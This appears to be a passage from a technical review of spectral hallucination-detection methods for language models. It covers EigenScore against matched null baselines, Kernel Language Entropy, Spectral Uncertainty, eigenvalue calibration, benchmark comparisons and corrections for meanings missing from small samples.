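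The result also depends on which weights are random. In a third experiment, the researchers kept the trained input embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomized only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, and a probe on the trained model's final layers explained significantly more than that. Comparing a trained model with this baseline tests what the later layers add, rather than what the whole model has learned, as a fully random baseline would. This baseline would also be stricter for EigenScore, because related words often have similar embeddings.

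### Plain competitors

A spectral score should also beat simpler scores that don't require eigenvalues, on the same answers and labels. The most obvious are answer length, the total variance of the K vectors after centring, and their average cosine similarity. Janiak and colleagues compared spectral scores with length, but no one seems to have made the other two comparisons yet.

The difference between two AUROCs needs a confidence interval, usually computed by resampling the questions with replacement many times and recalculating both AUROCs each time. If the interval includes zero, the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the spectral score.

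A null can also hold the average cosine fixed. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of a vision model, builds a null by shuffling the off-diagonal entries of a matrix that records how often pairs of features are active together. Shuffling a Gram matrix of unit-length answer vectors in the same way preserves the average cosine and the total variance, and changes only which pairs are similar. However, the shuffled matrix may have negative eigenvalues, so EigenScore, which uses the logarithm of each eigenvalue, may be undefined.

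### An example with two groups of answers

Suppose ten answers fall into two groups of five. All vectors have length 1, and the cosine similarity is 0.95 within each group and 0.93 between the groups. After centring, the largest eigenvalue is 0.15 and the other eight are 0.05 each. The direction that separates the groups therefore holds 0.15/0.55, or 27%, of the variance.

Whether this is surprising depends on the noise. The covariance matrix of ten centred vectors has nine nonzero eigenvalues. If the noise is spread evenly over m dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur edge puts the largest eigenvalue at up to about (1 + √(9/m))²/9 of their sum.

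| Dimensions the noise fills | Largest share that noise allows |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 12% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 50 | 23% |
| 30 | 27% |
| 20 | 31% |
| 10 | 42% |

The split is much larger than isotropic noise in all 4,096 dimensions would produce. But if wording changes the hidden states along only about 20 dimensions, noise alone can produce 31%, and the split is no longer evidence of two meanings. The conclusion changes at about 30 dimensions, and the researcher can't reliably estimate the number of dimensions from the ten answers. That estimate would have to come from paraphrases or other prompts, for example using the corrected participation ratio.

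These edges are exact only in the limit of very large matrices, so a real test should simulate the null. A standard approximation for smaller matrices suggests that, with noise in 20 dimensions, the largest share averages about 26% and exceeds 27% roughly a third of the time. With 999 simulated draws, p would be about 0.3, compared with 0.001 for isotropic noise.

A different null or statistic can change the result. Shuffling the 45 cosines would give a largest share of roughly 20%, so the split would beat that null. Noise in 20 dimensions is harder to beat because random vectors in a small space often fall into loose groups by chance. The rest of the spectrum could help tell the split from this noise, which would make the other eight eigenvalues very uneven, whereas they are exactly equal in this example. Real answers would not have such regular cosines. A researcher who wants to use the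 full spectrum should choose a statistic for it in advance.

Splitting the answers into groups lowers EigenScore only slightly. With α = 0.001 and natural logarithms, the score is −2.35 for these answers and −2.28 for ten ungrouped answers with the same average cosine. A change of only 0.005 in the average cosine would have an effect of the same size. If EigenScore detected errors in data like these, the average cosine would probably detect them about as well.

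### Matched nulls for attention

Dahlem and colleagues published one of the few tests of a spectral detector against matched nulls, although they used attention matrices, not hidden states. They wanted to know whether their results came from learned structure or from how their estimates behave in small matrices. For each HaluEval answer, they generated 50 random attention matrices with the same entropy as the real one. They then converted each score to a z-score by subtracting the mean of its null scores and dividing by their standard deviation.

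They tested conductance and the second singular value of the normalized attention matrix. This singular value is close to 1 when attention has a bottleneck, meaning the tokens nearly separate into two groups. The table gives the AUROC before and after scoring against the nulls.

| Score | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Flan-T5, cross-attention | Flan-T5, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.97 |
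| Second singular value | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.97 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.97 |

Dahlem and colleagues summarize this as a gain of 6 to 8 points on the models that started lower, BERT and GPT-2. That roughly matches the conductance results, but the second singular value gained 9 points for BERT and lost 1 for GPT-2. Most of the other AUROCs fell slightly or stayed the same. The signal therefore remains after the comparison, which is evidence against the small-matrix explanation. But these AUROCs do not appear to be controlled for length, and length alone reached 0.96 on this benchmark.

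A stricter null also preserved each token's degree, the total attention it receives. The AUROC of conductance then fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, while that of the second singular value stayed between 0.72 and 0.80. Conductance had mostly reflected which tokens receive the attention, whereas the second singular value also reflects which tokens attend to which. Conductance can still be useful as a detector, since degrees may differ meaningfully between right and wrong answers, but a much simpler measure of degree might work as well.

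### From structure to uncertainty

Beating a null shows that a spectrum has structure the null lacks, but not that the structure reflects uncertainty. Answers that beat a paraphrase null differ by more than ordinary rewording, but they may still be compatible. For example, one answer might say that an event took place in France and another that it took place in Paris, or some might add a sentence about a related subject. Dahlem and colleagues similarly note that their own results could reflect a third variable that affects both attention and correctness.

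*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures this gap for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that researchers try to interpret. The researchers assigned each feature to the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. They accepted the assignment if the token was more than four times as common as usual. This test rejected all 16 null features they tried, such as random directions.

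They then removed each accepted feature from the model's activations. If the assignment was right, the model should have become worse specifically at predicting that token. This happened for 45% of the 405 features they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. So the first test was informative, but more than half of the features that passed it lacked this further support.

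The removal test may have missed the expected effect in some of those features. The researchers checked the test on directions that should strongly affect a given token. It detected 90% of them in Pythia-160M, but the check failed in Pythia-410M, where removing the directions often had the wrong effect. They also acknowledge that they chose which null features to test, so a kind they didn't test might have passed.

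Tests of spectral scores need similar checks. A researcher can build sets of answers with known meanings and see whether the test distinguishes, for example, a set with five phrasings of "Paris" and five of "Rome" from a set with ten phrasings of "Paris". If it can't, a score's failure to beat the null on real answers is weak evidence about whether the model was uncertain.

### A testing procedure

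1. Before looking at the labels, fix the claim, score, layer, token position and the direction that indicates uncertainty.
2. Choose a null that keeps everything except the claimed structure. For disagreement between sampled answers, use paraphrases that match the real answers in length and repetition. For the tokens of one text, use surrogates with realistic covariance and token correlation.
3. Check that the null matches the data in average cosine, total variance and participation ratio, except where the claim predicts a difference.
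4. Run the full analysis on at least 999 null draws, including any choice of layer, and compute p. Correct for the number of questions tested, using more draws if necessary.
5. Confirm that the test detects sets of answers that are known to differ in meaning.
6. If the claim is about detecting errors, shuffle the labels among answers of similar length and subject. Compare the AUROC with those of length, total variance, average cosine and the same score from a model with random weights.
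7. Report every null and competitor, including those the score did not beat, and claim only what the successful comparisons support.

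## What evidence of real semantic uncertainty remains?

The best evidence for spectral scores comes from methods that measure similarity of meaning before they compute eigenvalues. These methods get similarity from an entailment model's outputs or from sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together), rather than from the answering model's hidden states. They often match or beat semantic entropy, and one can identify ambiguous questions. These results show that a spectrum can measure semantic uncertainty, but they are weaker evidence that the spectrum of raw hidden states does.

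### Entropy from a similarity matrix

Density-matrix methods start with a kernel, a table of similarities between K sampled answers in which each answer has similarity 1 to itself. Dividing the table by K makes its trace equal 1. If no eigenvalue is negative, the result is a density matrix, whose eigenvalues λ can be treated like probabilities because they add up to 1. The von Neumann entropy is the Shannon entropy of these eigenvalues, −Σ λ ln λ.

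Suppose a model answers "Paris" seven times and "Rome" three times, and the kernel gives the two answers a similarity of 0. The density matrix then has two nonzero eigenvalues, 0.7 and 0.3. Its entropy is 0.61, exactly the semantic entropy of the two clusters. If the similarity between the two answers is c and their shares are p and q, the eigenvalues are

λ = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4pq(1 − c²))).

The entropy falls to 0.49 when c is 0.5 and to 0.17 when c is 0.9. This drop is useful if the two answers nearly agree, but a direction that all vectors share would lower the entropy in the same way.

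Von Neumann entropy distinguishes rewording from a change in meaning better than EigenScore or effective rank does. Ten wordings of one answer with pairwise similarities of 0.9 have an entropy of 0.50, lower than the 0.69 of an even split between two unrelated answers. EigenScore and effective rank wrongly score the ten wordings higher. But the entropy of the ten wordings also exceeds that of the even split once their similarity drops below about 0.85. Even at 0.9, it is higher than the 0.33 of a set with nine identical answers and one unrelated answer.

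### Kernel Language Entropy

*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced von Neumann entropy as a measure of a language model's uncertainty, to address a weakness in semantic entropy. Semantic entropy treats any two answers as either equivalent or entirely different, so "apple" counts as no closer to "granny smith" than to "house".

Their method, KLE, builds a graph with one node per answer. An entailment model judges each pair of answers in both directions, and each judgment adds to the weight of the link between them. Entailment adds 1, neutral adds 0.5 and contradiction adds 0. The kernel is e^(−tL), rescaled to have trace 1, where L is the graph's Laplacian. It is called a heat kernel because it describes how heat would spread through the graph in time t.

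With ten answers and t = 0.3, the von Neumann entropy is 0.15 if all the answers entail one another, 1.30 if every pair is neutral and 2.30 if every pair is contradictory. Semantic entropy would be 0 in the first case and 2.30 in the other two. The choice of t matters, because a large t drives the von Neumann entropy of any connected graph towards zero. Nikitin and colleagues also prove that KLE can reproduce the semantic entropy of any clustering exactly, using a block-shaped kernel.

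The tests covered 12 models and five sets of questions, with ten answers per question. The heat-kernel version performed best overall. For Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC averaged 0.79 over the five sets, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. For Falcon 40B Instruct, the averages were 0.79 and 0.75. The gain was largest on SVAMP's arithmetic problems, where Llama's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.76. On Natural Questions, Falcon's fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

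The comparison is fairly clean because both methods use the same number of answers and the same kind of entailment model. The gain probably comes from allowing degrees of similarity. The entailment model also removes most differences in wording before the eigenvalues are computed, which a hidden-state score does not. Nikitin and colleagues leave kernels built from embeddings to future work. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies the idea to single claims, using von Neumann entropy to judge them from the relations in meaning between candidate tokens.

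### Can a spectrum recognise an ambiguous question?

A model's answers can vary because the model lacks knowledge or because the question has several valid readings. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber et al., 2026) separates the two with a method called Spectral Uncertainty. The paper's example of an ambiguous question is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about a team or a player.

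1. GPT-4o writes up to ten clarifications of the question, such as "Which team…" and "Which player…".
2. The model under test answers each clarification ten times.
3. A separate model turns the answers into sentence embeddings, and a kernel measures their similarity.
4. The entropy of all the answers together is the total uncertainty. The average entropy within each clarification is the part due to the model's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). The difference between them is the part due to ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty).

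If the model always names the New York Yankees for the first clarification and Yogi Berra for the second, and the two answers have similarity 0, the total uncertainty is 0.69, all of it due to ambiguity. If the model splits evenly between those two answers for every clarification, the total is still 0.69, but all of it is due to ignorance.

Ambiguous questions make a good test because human annotators decided which questions in AmbigQA were ambiguous, so the labels don't depend on the model's answers, however wordy they are. But the labels are only yes or no, so the test cannot show whether the entropy tracks the number of valid meanings.

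The table gives AUROCs for detecting ambiguity on AmbigQA and AmbigInst (a synthetic set of instructions), and for detecting wrong answers on the other two sets. Predictive kernel entropy uses the similarities between embeddings without computing eigenvalues. Clarification ensembling uses the same kind of clarifications as Spectral Uncertainty but sorts the answers into clusters.

| Test and model | Semantic entropy | KLE | Predictive kernel entropy | Clarification ensembling | Spectral Uncertainty |
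|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.499 | 0.484 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.456 | 0.451 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| AmbigInst, Phi-4 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.759 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.559 | 0.558 | 0.668 | 0.697 | 0.860 |
| TriviaQA, Phi-4 | 0.847 | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.895 | 0.919 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.716 | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
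| NQ, Phi-4 | 0.762 | 0.828 | 0.777 | 0.819 | 0.816 |
| NQ, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.706 | 0.749 | 0.750 |

The first three methods had only ten answers per question, while the two clarification methods had up to 100 and help from GPT-4o. Spectral Uncertainty's lead over clarification ensembling is therefore the best estimate of what the eigenvalues add. That lead is 15 to 16 points on AmbigInst, about 2 on TriviaQA and zero on NQ. On AmbigQA it is 6 points for Phi-4 and 1 for Llama 4, but with only 200 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of around 0.04.

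The decomposition also has a sample-size artifact. Suppose a question has only one reading and the model guesses, so that all 100 answers are unrelated. The entropy is ln 100 for all the answers together and ln 10 for the 10 answers within each clarification. The difference, 2.30, is counted as ambiguity although there is none. Using the same number of answers to estimate both entropies would avoid this.

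The number of clarifications also varies between questions, and the ambiguity score cannot exceed the logarithm of that number. If GPT-4o writes more clarifications for ambiguous questions, simply counting them might detect ambiguity. Walha and colleagues do not list that count among their baselines.

### Do calibrated eigenvalues fix the artifacts?

In *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models*, Gruber, Walha and colleagues (2026) examine when the largest eigenvalue of a density matrix can be read as the model's confidence in its main answer, so that 0.81 means 81% confidence. They compare the density matrix of the model's answers with one built from the reference answers. The model is calibrated if, among questions where its answers give the same matrix, the reference matrices average to that matrix.

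To improve calibration, they raised every eigenvalue to the power 1/T and divided each result by their sum. A temperature T above 1 makes the eigenvalues more equal. They chose T for each model and dataset using 300 questions with 100 answers each, minimizing the average of −yᵀ(ln D)y, where D is the predicted matrix and y is the embedding of the reference answer. They then tested this T on about 1,700 other questions with 20 answers each.

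The best scaling temperature, T, was above 1 for all three models on both TriviaQA and NQ, so Gruber and colleagues conclude that the models are systematically overconfident. For Phi-4 Mini on TriviaQA, T was 2.51, and scaling reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and target eigenvalues, from 0.36 to 0.21. Changing the model's sampling temperature instead reduced the error only to 0.30.

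The size of that error is hard to interpret. To estimate the target eigenvalue, Gruber and colleagues sort the questions into 40 clusters with similar predicted matrices, so a typical cluster has about 40 questions with different correct answers. Suppose a perfect model always gives the reference answer, and the reference answers in a cluster have pairwise similarities of 0.5. The predicted eigenvalue is then 1 but the target is only 0.51, so the perfect model looks badly overconfident. Gruber and colleagues prove that grouping by the largest eigenvalue alone creates this kind of bias, and they added the clustering to reduce it. But the matrices within a cluster had an average similarity of only 0.32 to 0.49, so some bias probably remains.

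The fitted temperatures are better evidence of overconfidence because fitting them doesn't require clusters. They could still partly reflect style, since a correct full sentence has a different embedding from a one-word reference answer.

Calibration changed error detection very little in most cases. The AUROC of the largest eigenvalue rose from 0.742 to 0.794 for Phi-4 on NQ, but changed by at most 0.01 in the other five settings. The AUROC of von Neumann entropy rose in three settings and fell in three. Before scaling, von Neumann entropy had a slightly higher AUROC than semantic entropy for all three models on TriviaQA (0.684, 0.818 and 0.814, compared with 0.673, 0.798 and 0.789), although the correctness labels came from ROUGE-L, which penalises long answers.

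Temperature scaling does not correct for sample size. If two unrelated meanings are equally likely, the largest eigenvalue should be 0.5, but it averages 0.62 with 10 answers, 0.59 with 20 and 0.54 with 100. A temperature fitted on 100 answers is therefore fitted to a slightly smaller bias than the detector has with 20. Gruber and colleagues found the same upward bias in their own data and chose 20 answers because adding more changed the estimate little. Scaling also leaves every zero eigenvalue at zero, so it cannot account for a meaning missing from the sample.

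Raising T can make the wording problem worse. When T goes from 1 to 2.51, the entropy of ten wordings of one answer, with similarities of 0.9, rises from 0.50 to 1.99, while the entropy of an even split between two unrelated answers stays at 0.69. Effective rank is the exponential of the von Neumann entropy at T = 2, because it uses the square roots of the eigenvalues.

The paper includes an example of this effect. Asked what Bollywood, Hollywood and Lollywood have in common, Phi-4 Mini gave 8 answers about the film industry and 12 about film-making in the Indian subcontinent. Scaling lowered the largest eigenvalue from 0.81 to 0.29. If the remaining 0.19 had been in a single direction, scaling would have lowered the largest eigenvalue only to 0.64. Because it fell to 0.29, the 0.19 must have been spread over roughly ten or more directions, far more than the two meanings. Much of the reduction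 therefore came from small differences among the answers.

Calibration does not remove anisotropy either. If all embeddings share a dominant direction, the model's answers and the reference answers will both have a large first eigenvalue, and the two eigenvalues can match whether or not the answers agree. In the extreme case, a detector that predicts the same matrix for every question, the average over all reference answers, is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

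### How EigenScore ranks against other detectors

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers 17 datasets, including question answering, summarization, mathematics, code and tool use. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the datasets. In self-evaluation, the model judges whether its own answer is correct. The last column gives the AUROC of the best classifier trained on hidden states.

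| Model | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.651 | 0.621 | 0.692 | 0.664 | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.623 | 0.603 | 0.653 | 0.732 | 0.697 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.648 | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.613 | 0.584 | 0.627 | 0.686 | 0.706 | 0.757 |

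EigenScore came between 11th and 13th out of 17 entries. It beat semantic entropy on all four models, but lexical similarity, which compares the wording of the same five sampled answers, did at least as well as EigenScore on every model. This suggests that in these tests the hidden states added little information beyond the wording. Perplexity also did better than EigenScore on every model, and it needs no extra answers. In a timing test with the smallest model, scoring 100 examples took 4.5 seconds with perplexity and 434 seconds with EigenScore, including the time to generate the samples.

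Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On code, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama-3.1-8B, the highest of any detector, but only 0.537 for Qwen3-14B. These figures are uncertain because one of the two code datasets has only about 33 test examples. Li and colleagues also use the test labels to choose each score's direction, which makes weak detectors look better than they are. Their version of EigenScore differs from the original, and the benchmark does not include KLE or Spectral Uncertainty.

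### Which artifacts did these studies control for?

| Study | Source of the matrix | Answer length | Number of answers | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikitin and colleagues | Entailment between answers | No control | Ten per question | Does not arise, because there are no vectors |
| Walha and colleagues | Sentence embeddings | No control | Ten for some methods, up to 100 for others | No control |
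| Gruber and colleagues | Sentence embeddings | No control; ROUGE-L labels | 20 per test question, after a check of convergence | No control |
| Li and colleagues | Hidden states, for EigenScore | No control | Five for every sampling method | Subtracts the average answer |

None of the four studies reports length-controlled AUROCs. Hidden-state features kept a moderate signal in the length-controlled tests on small models, but the methods most likely to measure meaning have not yet passed such a test. They also have not yet passed a comparison with paraphrases of a single answer.

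Length cannot easily explain why KLE beats semantic entropy, since both depend on the same kind of entailment judgments. But it could affect the comparison between von Neumann entropy and semantic entropy on TriviaQA, because the labels there came from ROUGE-L.

### Meanings that never appear in the sample

If a model gives a particular answer with probability 5%, ten independent samples will all miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. When they do, the matrix contains no information about that answer, so no function of its eigenvalues can recover it. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes 59 samples.

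The problem is worse when there are many rare meanings. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the expected number of unseen types as K(1 − 1/K)ⁿ for n draws from K equally likely types. With 20 equally likely meanings, ten answers miss 12 of them on average. The true entropy is 3.00, but no set of ten answers can score above 2.30.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed. *SENECA* (2026) describes the Good–Turing method, which estimates the total probability of all unseen kinds as the share of observations whose kind appears only once. Suppose ten answers contain four meanings, which occur 6, 2, 1 and 1 times. Two of the ten answers have a meaning that no other answer shares, so the estimated probability of unseen meanings is 20%. A standard correction for this unseen probability raises the semantic entropy from 1.09 to 1.42. Another approach,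 in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), is to keep sampling until a Bayesian estimate of the entropy is good enough.

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents SHADE, a method that combines a version of the Good–Turing estimate with a spectral count of meanings. The spectral count is Σ exp(−βλᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a normalized Laplacian built from entailment judgments and β is a constant. Each completely separate group of answers contributes an eigenvalue of zero, which adds 1 to the sum, and larger eigenvalues add less. SHADE takes a weighted average of the two estimates when few answers seem to be missing, and a smooth version of their maximum when many do.

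They tested it against the number of meanings found in 100 answers to the same question. The table gives the average error in that count and the mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers across four question sets.

| Answers | Error, simple count | Error, Good–Turing | Error, SHADE | AUROC, simple entropy | AUROC, SHADE | AUROC, KLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 2.86 | 0.671 | 0.694 | 0.654 |
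| 8 | 3.83 | 3.44 | 2.83 | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.660 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.01 | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.671 |

SHADE counts meanings more accurately than the other methods, but with ten answers its count is still off by three on average. Its lead in detecting errors is also gone by ten answers, so a more accurate count does not necessarily make a better detector. Small differences in AUROC deserve little weight, because simple entropy and discrete semantic entropy appear to be the same quantity, yet their reported AUROCs differ by 0.03 to 0.09. Pan and colleagues did not control for answer length either.

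These corrections do not help when all the sampled answers agree. No meaning then occurs just once, so the estimated missing probability is zero, and SHADE gives five unanimous answers the same score as fifty, although fifty are much stronger evidence. With ten unanimous answers, the 95% upper limit on the combined probability of all other meanings is about 26%, compared with about 6% for fifty.
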